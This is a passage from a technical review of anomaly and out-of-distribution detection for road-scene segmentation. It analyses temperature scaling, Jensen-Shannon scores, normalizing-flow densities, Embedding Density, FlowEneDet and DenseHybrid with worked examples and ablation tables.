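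Grcić and colleagues leave the change of sign implicit. Their formula has no minus sign, yet they mark a pixel as unknown when its score exceeds the threshold. Taken literally, this rule would flag the most confident pixels and turn an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1. Other researchers state the change explicitly. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (2025) negates its confidence scores so that higher values mean "more likely unfamiliar", and *DriveOSS* (2026), a benchmark for three-dimensional driving data, orients all its scores the same way.

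Using one measure for both training and detection is tidier than training with KL and then scoring by maximum softmax, as earlier methods did. The JS score still has softmax's weakness of ignoring any constant added to all the logits. Grcić and colleagues found that training on generated patches also separated the maximum logits of known and unknown pixels more clearly on the Fishyscapes validation images, so the overall level of the logits contains information that the JS score discards. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* combines softmax entropy with energy, a score that depends on the level of the logits, because energy alone flagged many ordinary background pixels.

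### How temperature separates objects from borders

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by $T$ before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{\exp(s_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}.$$

Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace temperature scaling back to a 1958 statistical test by Cox. They prove that raising the temperature raises the entropy of a prediction, and that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes the predicted class. Raising a segmentation network's temperature therefore leaves its class map unchanged. But it moves the predictions at different pixels towards uniform by different amounts, so the ranking of pixels by anomaly score can change.

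Take the maximum softmax probability with 19 classes. A pixel on the border between road and pavement might have two logits of 8 and seventeen of 0. An unknown object might have one logit of 8 and eighteen of 5. At $T=1$, the border pixel's maximum probability is

$$\frac{e^{8}}{2e^{8}+17} = 0.50,$$

and the object's is

$$\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+18e^{5}} = 0.53.$$

The harmless border thus looks slightly more anomalous than the object. At $T=2$, the logit of 8 becomes 4 and the logits of 5 become 2.5. The object's eighteen weaker classes together now have four times the probability of the leading one, and its maximum probability falls to 0.20. The border pixel's maximum probability falls only to 0.43, because its other classes are still far behind the two leaders. The object now looks more anomalous than the border.

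The table also includes a harder case, an object that the network labels with 0.97 confidence. In every column, a lower value means a more anomalous pixel.

| Pixel | Logits | Max softmax, T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 10 | JS, T = 1 | JS, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border | 8, 8, seventeen 0s | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.104 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Unknown object | 8, eighteen 5s | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.070 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
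| Unknown object, confident label | 8, eighteen 1.5s | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.096 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

JS already separates the first object from the border at $T=1$ because it uses the whole distribution, not only the largest probability. But it ranks the confidently labelled object as slightly less anomalous than the border, and raising the temperature to 2 corrects this. Maximum softmax needs a much higher temperature to rank that object correctly, which may help explain why Grcić and colleagues found that the best temperature was 10 for maximum softmax and 2 for the divergences.

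At very high temperatures, the maximum softmax probability is approximately

$$\frac1K\left(1 + \frac{s_{\max} - \bar s}{T}\right),$$

where $\bar s$ is the mean logit. The ranking then depends only on how far the largest logit lies above the mean, which is 7.2 for the border, 6.2 for the confidently labelled object and 2.8 for the other. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) makes the same point when it describes a high temperature as turning the softmax score back into a comparison of logits.

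In the 2020 paper, Grcić and colleagues observe that border pixels typically have two dominant logits and that the outliers their detector missed do not. The method assumes that other unknown objects also lack two dominant logits. But an unknown vehicle that resembles both a car and a truck could have them, and a higher temperature would then make it look more like an ordinary border.

Temperature scaling had two uses before NFlowJS. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommended it for calibration, which adjusts a network's confidence to match how often it is right. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) used it to detect unfamiliar images. Their method, ODIN, also alters each image slightly to raise the network's confidence, which rises more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. With CIFAR-10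 as the known data, the two steps together reduced the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3% in one test. Liang and colleagues tried temperatures of up to 1,000, far higher than those used for calibration. After such scaling, the probabilities are all close to $1/K$ and no longer reflect how likely the label is to be correct, but they can still be used to rank images.

### Ablations of the loss and the score

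Grcić and colleagues compared combinations of loss and score on the validation images of AnomalyTrack and ObstacleTrack. They tuned the loss weight separately for each loss and used the best temperature for each type of score. The figures are means over the last three training epochs, with the spread between those epochs.

| Loss in patches | Anomaly score | AP, AnomalyTrack (%) | AP, ObstacleTrack (%) | FPR95, AnomalyTrack (%) | FPR95, ObstacleTrack (%) |
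|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Max softmax | 57.5 ± 0.7 | 95.1 ± 0.2 | 29.0 ± 1.7 | 0.2 ± 0.1 |
| Forward KL | Forward KL | 55.7 ± 0.4 | 94.3 ± 0.2 | 26.3 ± 1.3 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |
| Reverse KL | Reverse KL | 57.0 ± 0.3 | 94.4 ± 0.1 | 28.9 ± 0.3 | 0.3 ± 0.0 |
| JS | Max softmax | 63.0 ± 0.5 | 96.1 ± 0.2 | 22.8 ± 0.7 | 0.2 ± 0.0 |
| JS | JS | 63.3 ± 0.6 | 95.8 ± 0.2 | 19.8 ± 0.8 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |

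Most of the gain from JS comes from using it as the loss. With maximum softmax as the score, replacing forward KL with JS in the loss raised AP on AnomalyTrack by 5.5 points and lowered FPR95 by 6.2. Also using JS as the score lowered FPR95 by another 3 points but left AP almost the same, and on ObstacleTrack AP fell slightly.

The evidence for matching the loss and the score is therefore only modest. With forward KL, the matching score lowered FPR95 but also lowered AP on both sets. Grcić and colleagues also argue for the JS score because the all-JS version outperformed the all-reverse-KL version, but the two versions differ in their loss as well.

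The results for reverse KL leave it unclear why JS works better. The push from reverse KL fades at high confidence about as quickly as that from JS, so it should also protect convincing road pixels. Yet reverse KL did no better overall than forward KL with maximum softmax. In the preprint, Grcić and colleagues say it beats that combination on three of the four measures, but the figures show a lead on only one, by 0.1 points, and the journal version drops the claim. Either the weaker push on confident pixels explains only part of JS's advantage, or other differences, such as how the loss treats moderately confident pixels, matter more than expected. A run with reverse KL as the loss and maximum softmax as the score would separate the effect of the loss from that of the score.

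Temperature affected FPR95 more than the choice of loss did. The results below use JS as both the loss and the score.

| Temperature | AP, AnomalyTrack (%) | AP, ObstacleTrack (%) | FPR95, AnomalyTrack (%) | FPR95, ObstacleTrack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7 ± 0.5 | 92.6 ± 0.3 | 40.0 ± 0.8 | 1.1 ± 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 62.7 ± 0.6 | 95.3 ± 0.2 | 23.7 ± 0.9 | 0.2 ± 0.0 |
| 2 | 63.3 ± 0.6 | 95.8 ± 0.2 | 19.8 ± 0.8 | 0.1 ± 0.0 |

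Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halved FPR95 on AnomalyTrack but raised AP by less than four points. This fits the explanation based on borders, because at a low temperature many border pixels score higher than anomalous pixels that the model labels confidently, and FPR95 is sensitive to this. Temperatures above 2 gave worse results. Without temperature scaling, NFlowJS would have a higher FPR95 on AnomalyTrack than forward KL with a well-tuned maximum softmax score. A fair comparison of losses therefore has to tune the temperature for each loss, as this comparison did.

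For validation, Chan and colleagues supply only 10 labelled images with AnomalyTrack and 30 with ObstacleTrack, apart from the hidden test images. In a set of 10 images, one large animal can account for a sizeable share of the anomalous pixels. The spreads in the tables do not reflect this, because they come from successive epochs of one training run, evaluated on the same images. Scores could vary much more with a new run or a new set of images. A gain of 5.5 points from the loss, in the same direction on both sets, is probably real, but differences of less than a point mean little. On ObstacleTrack, every version at its best temperature has an AP of at least 94.3%, which makes them hard to tell apart.

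### Time per image

NFlowJS adds little computing time at test time because it runs the flow only during training. On a two-megapixel image, Grcić and colleagues measured 46.5 milliseconds for the segmentation network and 7.8 more for the anomaly score, which lowers the rate from 21.5 to 18.4 images per second. ODIN added 149.1 milliseconds to the same network because it alters the image, which requires a backward pass to compute gradients and then a second forward pass.

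The JS score slows a fast network by a larger proportion. Delić and colleagues tested a small network on 720×1280 pixel images, with a less powerful graphics card. The network processed 52 images per second with the JS score, 70 with the DenseHybrid score and 74 with the output of an OOD head. The JS score took about 19 milliseconds per image and the OOD head about 13. The JS score is fast compared with dropout, resynthesis or ODIN, but it was the slowest of the four single-pass scores they timed.

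## Density as an anomaly score

A density model estimates how probable a piece of image content is among the training images, whereas a classifier only compares the known classes with one another. If the model fits the density $p(x)$ of street content well, a sofa on the road should get a low value, and $-\ln p(x)$ can serve as the anomaly score. The idea goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. It is attractive because it needs no negatives. A density must also integrate to one, so it cannot be high everywhere, whereas a classifier can be confident about almost any input. A normalizing flow computes its density exactly using the change-of-variables formula.

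### High density for the wrong images

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on small images in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* and found that it can fail completely. They trained Glow, a flow built from coupling layers, on one collection and measured the density it assigned to images from another. The results are in bits per value, $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image, so fewer bits mean a higher density.

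| Flow trained on | Test images | Bits per value |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 3.46 |
| | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.39 |
| | A single constant colour | 0.59 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.96 |
| | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.83 |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the gap of about 1.07 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The flow therefore gives a typical house-number image a density about $2^{3300}$ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image, the kind it was trained on. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, and averaging five separately trained flows did not help. In the reverse case, a flow trained on house numbers correctly gave CIFAR-10 images a lower density.

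Part of the explanation is that a point can have a very high density and still be nothing like a typical sample. For example, a sample of 3,072 independent values from a standard Gaussian typically has a log-density about 1,536 below the maximum, because log-density falls by half the squared distance from the centre. An input whose values vary only half as much is closer to the centre, so its log-density is only about 384 below the maximum. That is about 1,152 higher than a typical sample's, even though the Gaussian almost never produces such an input.

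House numbers have a similar relation to CIFAR-10. Their pixel values have about the same average but vary less, so they "sit inside" CIFAR-10, as Nalisnick and colleagues put it. The team derived this explanation from a rough approximation, for a simplified flow that changes volume equally for every image. But the explanation predicted that moving pixel values towards mid-grey would raise the density, and this happened with both collections.

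A detector can flag inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed a test of this kind, which detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases. However, the test judges a batch of inputs that are all familiar or all unfamiliar, while a car usually encounters one unknown object among many known ones. The test also fails when familiar and unfamiliar images have similar densities.

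### Simple images and predictable pixels

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) ranked a dozen image collections by their density under a flow trained on CIFAR-10. Images of one constant colour had the highest density, followed by characters and clothing on black backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest, just below colourful photographs of traffic signs.

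To isolate the effect, they took noise images and averaged the pixels in ever larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The density rose at every step. They then measured each image's complexity by its file size after lossless compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-density was stronger than −0.9, so the density provided little information beyond the compressed size.

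Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size $L(x)$, also in bits per value:

$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x).$$

Suppose the flow uses 2.4 bits per value to encode a house number and 3.5 for a CIFAR-10 photograph, while the compressor uses 2.2 and 4.5. (The compressor's figures are invented.) Subtracting the compressor's figure from the flow's gives scores of 0.2 and −1.0, so the house number now looks more anomalous. The compressor acts as a general model of all images, and the score compares how well it and the trained flow predict the input.

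With Glow, this correction raised AUROC on house numbers from 8.3% to 95.0%. It helped much less when the unfamiliar images were about as complex as the known ones. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with other classes, AUROC rose from 58.2% to 73.6%, and with another generative model it stayed close to chance. Switching to diffusion models does not remove the underlying problem, since *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity dramatically affects their likelihoods too.

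Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced the effect to the coupling layers. Such a layer can be written as

$$y_1 = x_1, \qquad y_2 = \big(x_2 - m(x_1)\big)\, e^{s(x_1)},$$

where $m$ is a prediction of the second half of the pixels from the first. The log-determinant rewards a large scale $s$, but a large scale also magnifies the prediction error, which lowers the Gaussian term. For a typical error $r$, the best compromise is $e^s = 1/r$, and each pixel then adds about $-\ln r - \tfrac12$ to the log-density, leaving out a constant. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 gives 1.8 and an error of 0.01 gives 4.1. The density is therefore high wherever pixels are easy to predict from their neighbours.

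Neighbouring pixels tend to be alike in almost any photograph, so a network can predict them well in images of objects it never saw in training. A smooth cardboard box on a road could easily get a higher density than the leaves of an ordinary tree.

Making the prediction harder helped only partly. Kirichenko and colleagues had each layer predict one half of the image from the other, so that it could not use adjacent pixels. But the first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to reconstruct the top almost perfectly, even when a flow trained on clothing was given digits. Restricting the prediction networks to a bottleneck of 10 to 100 numbers did lead that flow to assign clothing a higher density than digits. A flow trained on faces, however, still assigned house numbers a slightly higher density than faces.

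Kirichenko and colleagues also prove a more basic limitation. For any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, there is another density with the same values on all the training images and arbitrarily high values on the unfamiliar ones. This is possible because tiny regions around the training images contain hardly any probability, so the rest can be moved elsewhere. Both densities have the same likelihood on the training images, so maximum-likelihood training doesn't favor either one, and the architecture largely determines which unfamiliar images get a low density.

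### Density of features

If a flow fitted to pixels captures the wrong properties, it can be fitted to the feature vectors of a trained network instead. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted Real NVP to features from an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing the training dataset from another dataset.

| Flow trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, pixels (%) | AUROC, features (%) |
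|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | SVHN | 6.3 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 56.0 | 99.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 6.0 | 73.3 |

The feature vectors had 1,792 values, compared with 3,072 for the images, so the lower dimension alone is unlikely to explain the change. But the classifier was trained on a large labelled dataset with many categories, so this is a less pure test of density than the pixel experiment.

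In *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*, Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) used a flow to model the last features of a classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The flow separated ImageNet from pictures of textures with an AUROC of 98.2%, nearly 8 points above the next best method. On photographs of places it reached only 72.5%, below the 80.5% of maximum softmax. With a newer classifier the gaps were smaller, but places were still the flow's weakest case.

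Fitting the features more closely made detection worse, so a better density model is evidently not always a better detector, even in feature space. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, AUROC on house numbers fell from 96.1% at the start of training to 84.4% after nearly a thousand epochs. The density of the house numbers rose along with that of the known images, so Cook and colleagues stopped training after one epoch. They also found that the choice of flow architecture mattered little.

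### Embedding Density on road images

Blum and colleagues brought feature density to segmentation with a method called Embedding Density. They ran a trained segmentation network on the Cityscapes images, collected the feature vectors from an intermediate layer and fitted a Real NVP flow to them. For a new image, the flow gives $-\ln p$ at each location of the feature grid, and the method enlarges this map to image size. They modeled features rather than pixels because a whole street scene was too complex, and because the density at one pixel would have to depend on a very large area around it.

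Densities from different layers have different scales, so Blum and colleagues subtracted each layer's average $-\ln p$ on the training data. In one version, they then took the minimum over the layers, so that a location counts as anomalous only if its features are improbable in all of them.

The results vary enormously. Grcić and Šegvić list them for four test sets.

| Test set | Scored area | AP (%) | FPR95 (%) |
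|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | Whole image | 62.1 | 17.4 |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | Whole image | 4.3 | 47.2 |
| LostAndFound-noKnown | Road | 61.7 | 10.4 |
| ObstacleTrack | Road | 0.8 | 46.4 |

The two LostAndFound rows use images from the same source, but not exactly the same images. They differ mainly in that Fishyscapes also evaluates the area around the road. This includes industrial areas, small residential streets and large car parks, which look unlike the streets of Cityscapes, and a density model cannot distinguish an unfamiliar wall from an unfamiliar object. The method works fairly well on the road itself, where LostAndFound resembles Cityscapes in camera, lighting and region.

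In ObstacleTrack, the road surface is often unfamiliar too. Embedding Density's AP there is 0.8%, barely above the 0.3% of random scores, and Shoeb and colleagues list it last of 25 methods by AP. At the object level, its predictions covered the obstacles better than those of maximum softmax, with a mean sIoU of 35.6% against 19.7%. But on average, obstacles made up only 2.9% of a predicted region, so the method also responded to a lot of ordinary road.

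The web-based version of Fishyscapes provides further evidence that appearance drives the score. Between March and June 2019, Blum and colleagues improved how they blended objects into the scenes, and the AP of Embedding Density fell from 78.9% to 41.9%. The objects also changed, but the AP of maximum softmax stayed at about 18%, so the new objects were probably not much harder in general. Much of Embedding Density's earlier score seems to have come from visible differences between the pasted object and the surrounding photograph.

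### Feature collapse

Grcić and Šegvić point to feature collapse as another weakness of detectors that rely on pre-trained features. Training rewards a classifier for preserving differences between the known classes, but not for preserving other information. It may therefore map an unknown object to almost the same feature vector as a known one. For instance, if a network recognises road mainly by its flat grey surface and its position in the image, it could give a grey plastic sheet on the road the features of asphalt. If two inputs have the same feature vector, any density fitted to the features gives them the same score, however accurate the density is.

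A flow on pixels avoids feature collapse because an invertible function cannot discard information, but it gives too much weight to texture and smoothness. A flow on features can only use the information the classifier kept. The weak results of Cook and colleagues on photographs of places would be consistent with feature collapse. Most of Embedding Density's failures on ObstacleTrack have the opposite problem, because the features changed with differences in road surface that should not have mattered.

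### FlowEneDet

Gudovskiy, Okuno and Nakata (2023), in *Concurrent Misclassification and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation*, replaced the long feature vector with two numbers per pixel. Both come from the free energy of the logits,

$$E = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s_k),$$

which is low when at least one logit is large. Their detector, FlowEneDet, passes these numbers through a small flow that also looks at neighbouring pixels. One version adds 32 values averaged from the network's features. The segmentation network itself stays fixed, so its accuracy on known classes does not change.

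Unlike Embedding Density, FlowEneDet also learns from negatives, which are the Cityscapes pixels that the network misclassifies or that have no class label. The flow models the energies of correctly classified and negative pixels, and Bayes' rule turns the two likelihoods into the probability that a pixel is negative. The training loss is equivalent to binary cross-entropy, so FlowEneDet is in effect a classifier built from densities.

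With the extra features, and with scores averaged over three image sizes, it reached an AP of 50.2% on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, 79.8% on LostAndFound-noKnown and 73.7% on ObstacleTrack. FPR95 was at most 5.2% on all three. Part of the advantage over Embedding Density comes from a newer transformer network, but the flow also improves the results. With an older network like the one Blum and colleagues used, a version without the extra features had an AP of 37.1% on the validation images of Fishyscapes LostAndFound, compared with 25.8% for the energy alone. Averaging over image sizes also improves the results considerably, but it cut the speed from 3.6 images per second to 0.9.

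The 32 feature values did not help everywhere. On the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static, they lowered AP from 67.8% to 61.1% and raised FPR95 from 21.6% to 32.0%. Gudovskiy and colleagues suspect that their simple averaging of the features caused the drop in performance.

Surprisingly, unlabelled Cityscapes content works as a source of negatives here. When Blum and colleagues trained an entire segmentation network to have high entropy on this content, AP on real obstacles was lower than without that training. The unlabelled content may work for FlowEneDet because the method also uses misclassified pixels as negatives, or because a model that receives little more than energies as input has less opportunity to memorise what the content looks like.

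Because FlowEneDet trains on misclassified pixels, it can also reject known content that the network labels wrongly. On Cityscapes images with artificial snow, Gudovskiy and colleagues measured an open-mIoU of 35.8% without a detector, 45.6% with the energy alone and 51.5% with the basic FlowEneDet. In the 2025 survey by Shoeb and colleagues, FlowEneDet ranks fifth of 16 methods by AP on LostAndFound-noKnown and fifteenth of 25 on ObstacleTrack. DOoD, which they also class as generative, likewise does better on LostAndFound-noKnown, with an AP of 79.5%, than on ObstacleTrack, with 64.3%.

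### Reading a density from the logits

DenseHybrid needs no separate density model at all. Grcić and Šegvić follow earlier research on energy-based models and interpret each exponentiated logit as an unnormalized joint density of a class and the image content at a pixel:

$$p(k, x) = \frac{\exp(s_k)}{Z}.$$

Summing over the classes gives the density of the content itself:

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s_k) = \frac{\hat p(x)}{Z}, \qquad \ln \hat p(x) = \ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(s_k).$$

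The last expression is the log-sum-exp of the logits, or the negative free energy. Dividing $p(k,x)$ by $p(x)$ cancels $Z$ and gives the ordinary softmax probability, so the new interpretation does not change the classifier. It gives a meaning to the overall level of the logits, which does not affect the softmax probabilities. For example, adding 5 to every logit at a pixel raises $\ln \hat p$ by 5.

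The constant $Z$ makes the density integrate to one, but computing it would require summing over all possible images. At test time $Z$ can be ignored, because $\ln Z$ is the same for every pixel and doesn't affect the ranking. During training, however, if the loss were only $-\ln \hat p(x)$ on street content, the network could lower it indefinitely by raising all its logits everywhere.

Negatives solve the problem. Grcić and Šegvić raise the density on inliers and lower it on pasted patches:

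$$L_x = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\ln p(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\ln p(x)].$$

Since $\ln p(x) = \ln \hat p(x) - \ln Z$, the inlier term contributes $+\ln Z$ and the negative term $-\ln Z$. The two cancel:

$$L_x = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}[\ln \hat p(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}[\ln \hat p(x)].$$

Grcić and Šegvić then simplify this loss. The log-sum-exp is never smaller than any single logit, so $-\ln \hat p(x) \le -s_y$ for the correct class $y$. Replacing the inlier term with $-s_y$ therefore gives an upper bound on $L_x$. The ordinary class loss, $-s_y + \ln \hat p(x)$, already contains $-s_y$, and they keep only one copy. The density loss then adds only a term that lowers the log-sum-exp on negatives.

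DenseHybrid also has an OOD head like that of Bevandić and colleagues, which outputs the outlier probability $q$. The complete loss, without its weights, is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ln p_y + \ln(1-q)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ln q - \ln \hat p(x)\big].$$

On road images, the density term has a tenth of the weight of the OOD head's terms.

The anomaly score combines the two outputs:

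$$s_H(x) = \ln P(\text{outlier} \mid x) - \ln \hat p(x) = \ln q - \ln \hat p(x).$$

The anomaly score is high when the head rates the pixel as a likely outlier and the density is low. Made-up example pixels with three classes (road, pavement, building) show how the parts of the score interact.

| Pixel | Logits | $q$ | $\ln \hat p$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 12, 2, 1 | 0.05 | 12.0 | −15.0 |
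| Border of road and pavement | 8, 8, 0 | 0.05 | 8.7 | −11.7 |
| Unknown object | 3, 2, 2 | 0.6 | 3.6 | −4.1 |
| Unknown object that the head misses | 3, 2, 2 | 0.05 | 3.6 | −6.5 |
| Unknown object with road-like logits | 12, 2, 1 | 0.9 | 12.0 | −12.1 |

For the road pixel, the log-sum-exp is 12.0 and $\ln 0.05$ is −3.0, so the score is −15.0. For the unknown object, the log-sum-exp is $\ln(e^3 + 2e^2) = 3.55$ and $\ln 0.6$ is −0.51, so the score is −4.1. The object scores 10.9 higher than the road, and 8.4 of that difference comes from the density. Even when the head misses the object, the object's score stays well above those of the road and the border.

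The head is less able to correct the opposite mistake, a density that is too high for an outlier. In the last row, the head gives the pixel a 90% probability of being an outlier, but the high density keeps the pixel's score slightly below that of the harmless border. Since $\ln q$ cannot exceed zero, raising $q$ from 0.05 to 1 adds only about 3 to the score, while a very small $q$ can subtract much more and so suppress a false alarm. Grcić and Šegvić describe the formula as giving the two components equal influence, but their derivation assumes that both have the same spread, and they leave other combinations to future research.

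Using the logits also adds little computation time. On a two-megapixel image, DenseHybrid added 2.8 milliseconds to the 60.9 milliseconds that segmentation took. Grcić and Šegvić found that a medium-sized flow, evaluated on overlapping crops of 128×128 pixels, would make the whole procedure 42 times slower.

### What each component contributes

The ablation on the Fishyscapes validation images scores the same trained model in three ways. Real negatives are objects cut from ADE20k, and synthetic negatives come from a flow trained jointly with the network, as in NFlowJS.

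| Negatives | Score | AP, LostAndFound (%) | FPR95, LostAndFound (%) | AP, Static (%) | FPR95, Static (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | OOD head | 46.5 | 38.3 | 53.5 | 30.9 |
| Real | Density | 58.2 | 7.3 | 58.0 | 5.3 |
| Real | Both | 60.5 | 6.0 | 63.1 | 4.2 |
| Synthetic | OOD head | 30.1 | 35.0 | 48.8 | 39.8 |
| Synthetic | Density | 58.1 | 9.0 | 44.6 | 9.5 |
| Synthetic | Both | 60.2 | 7.9 | 52.1 | 7.7 |

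The combined score is best in every column for both kinds of negative. But on the real obstacles of LostAndFound, adding the head to the density raises AP by only about two points. Replacing photographs with synthetic patches lowered the head's score there by 16 points but left the density's almost unchanged. This may be the strongest evidence in the ablation for using density with generated negatives, because the head is the part that can most easily learn to recognise the generator's patches.

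On Static, the density's AP fell 13 points with synthetic negatives. The head then had the higher AP, 48.8% to 44.6%, although Grcić and Šegvić write that the density outperforms the head with both kinds of negative. The head's FPR95 was four times the density's. The head thus ranked its most confident detections better, while the density missed fewer difficult pixels at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

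The density score is closely related to the maximum logit. Grcić and Šegvić report a correlation of 0.98 between the maximum logit and the free energy, which is expected when one logit dominates the sum. They also report that the maximum logit without training on negatives reaches an AP of 14.6% on the same LostAndFound images. Most of the improvement to 58% therefore probably comes from training the logits to be low on negatives rather than from replacing the maximum with a log-sum-exp.

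Grcić and Šegvić also replaced the log-sum-exp with a flow fitted to the feature vector at each location. Embedding Density is similar, but they trained their flow together with the network and used real negatives. On Static, the flow had an AP of 61.7%, slightly better than the log-sum-exp. On LostAndFound, its AP was 5.7% and its FPR95 58.9%, and adding the OOD head raised AP only to 6.5%. They attribute the poor LostAndFound results to the resolution of the features, which is four times coarser than the image and could hide small obstacles. This is plausible, since the objects in Static are larger. But Embedding Density has a nearly identical gap on the test images, with an AP of 62.1% on Static and 4.3% on LostAndFound, so the sensitivity of features to unfamiliar surroundings may be as important. Fitting a flow to full-resolution features could distinguish between the two explanations.

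The ablation used small validation sets and only one segmentation network. With three other networks, the combined score had an AP between 17.7% and 38.3% on LostAndFound, although it did better on Static than with the original network. Changing the network can therefore affect the result far more than adding the OOD head does.

On everyday photographs from COCO, the density and the head perform more similarly, and combining them helps more. Training on Pascal images gave an open-mIoU of 35.8% for the density alone, 36.3% for the head alone and 41.0% for both together. Training on COCO images gave 15.2%, 12.0% and 16.3%.

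### Why partly independent errors help

An OOD head can misjudge unknown content in directions that its negatives do not cover. A density learned from the inliers should fall off in every direction, but it may follow the edge of the inlier data only roughly. In the two-dimensional example of Grcić and Šegvić, the density alone has an FPR95 of 21.5%. Combining it with the classifier gives 14.5%, lower than either component alone, because when one misjudges a point, the other often gives it a clear score.

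Grcić and Šegvić also give a more formal argument. Let $f(x)$ be +1 for anomalies and −1 for inliers, and rescale each score to have mean 0 and variance 1. Each score is then $f(x)$ plus an error, $\epsilon_D$ for the head and $\epsilon_G$ for the density. The average of the two scores has the squared error

$$E_H = \tfrac14 E_D + \tfrac14 E_G + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\epsilon_D\,\epsilon_G].$$

If the errors are unrelated and average to zero, the last term is zero, and combining two equally good scores halves the error. Under the same conditions, combining unequal scores beats the better one as long as the other has less than three times its error. If the errors are identical, averaging changes nothing, which is why combining the maximum logit with the free energy would be pointless.

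On COCO, the correlation between the errors of the head and the density was 0.59 in one test and 0.56 in the other. In the Pascal test, the better component had a squared error of 1.09 and the other 1.33. The formula gives a squared error of about 1.03 for the average of the two components, so the condition narrowly holds.

Even this small gain is a doubtful explanation for the combined score's better results. Averaging two partly correlated scores produces a smaller spread, which reduces squared error without changing the order of the pixels. AP and FPR95 depend only on that order. If the average is rescaled to variance 1, like its components, the published figures imply an error of about 1.13, slightly worse than that of the better component alone. The same calculation gives a similar result for the other COCO test. The evidence that the combined score ranks pixels better therefore comes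 from the measured gains rather than the inequality. Those gains are consistent with a simpler explanation, that the head and the density make errors in different places. Grcić and Šegvić do not report error correlations for road images, including LostAndFound, where the gain from combining the scores was smaller.

### Whether the result is still a density

A true density can rise in one place only if it falls in another. DenseHybrid's loss drops this constraint when $Z$ cancels. $L_x$ raises $\ln \hat p$ for content that is more common among inliers than among negatives, and lowers it for content that is less common. The loss sets no level at which this should stop, so the inlier density does not minimize it. $L_x$ would raise $\ln \hat p$ indefinitely for both a rare known object and ordinary asphalt, although their true densities differ greatly. In practice, the term's low weight and a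 short second round of training (five to ten epochs) limit how far the values can go.

The simplified loss moves even further from density estimation. Adding the same constant to all the logits of an inlier pixel does not change the class loss. Grcić and Šegvić therefore removed the only term that directly raised the overall level of the logits on inliers when they dropped the second copy of $-s_y$. The class loss can still raise the log-sum-exp indirectly, because it increases the correct logit while lowering the others, but the only remaining term that acts on the log-sum-exp directly lowers it on negatives.

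It is therefore more accurate to call $\hat p$ a score for how much a pixel resembles inliers rather than negatives. This is not in itself a drawback for ranking pixels. Flows have normalized densities, yet they assigned higher density to house numbers than to their training images, and the correction by Serrà and colleagues worked because it compared the flow with a second model. Training against negatives also provides a comparison, which keeps the score from depending mainly on how smooth the content is.

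The drawback is that the score again depends on the negatives. If the OOD head were perfect, $q$ would already contain the ratio between the densities of negatives and inliers, so the log-sum-exp could not improve the score for content like the training negatives. It is useful for content unlike them, where the loss does not directly constrain the score, which depends on how the network generalises.

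Kirichenko and colleagues tested this kind of generalisation by training a Real NVP flow to give high density to CIFAR-10 and low density to CelebA. The flow separated the two datasets clearly, but it gave images of house numbers, which were not in its training data, about the same density as CIFAR-10. When they used house numbers as the negatives instead, the faces in CelebA received about the same density as CIFAR-10. A segmentation network has features that a flow on pixels lacks, and the nearly equal results with real and synthetic negatives on LostAndFound suggest that it generalises better. The 13-point drop on Static shows that the choice of negatives can still affect the density as well as the OOD head.

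## Results on road scenes

The NFlowJS detector trains without real negatives, so its scores on real obstacles are the main evidence for whether generated patches can replace photographs. Grcić and colleagues report the same scores in the preprint and the journal version. The table compares them with those of two older methods, maximum softmax score and SynBoost. SynBoost combines uncertainty scores with image resynthesis, trains on real negatives and needs about a second per image. Each cell gives AP and FPR95 in percent.

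| Test set | Maximum softmax | SynBoost | NFlowJS |
|---|---|---|---|
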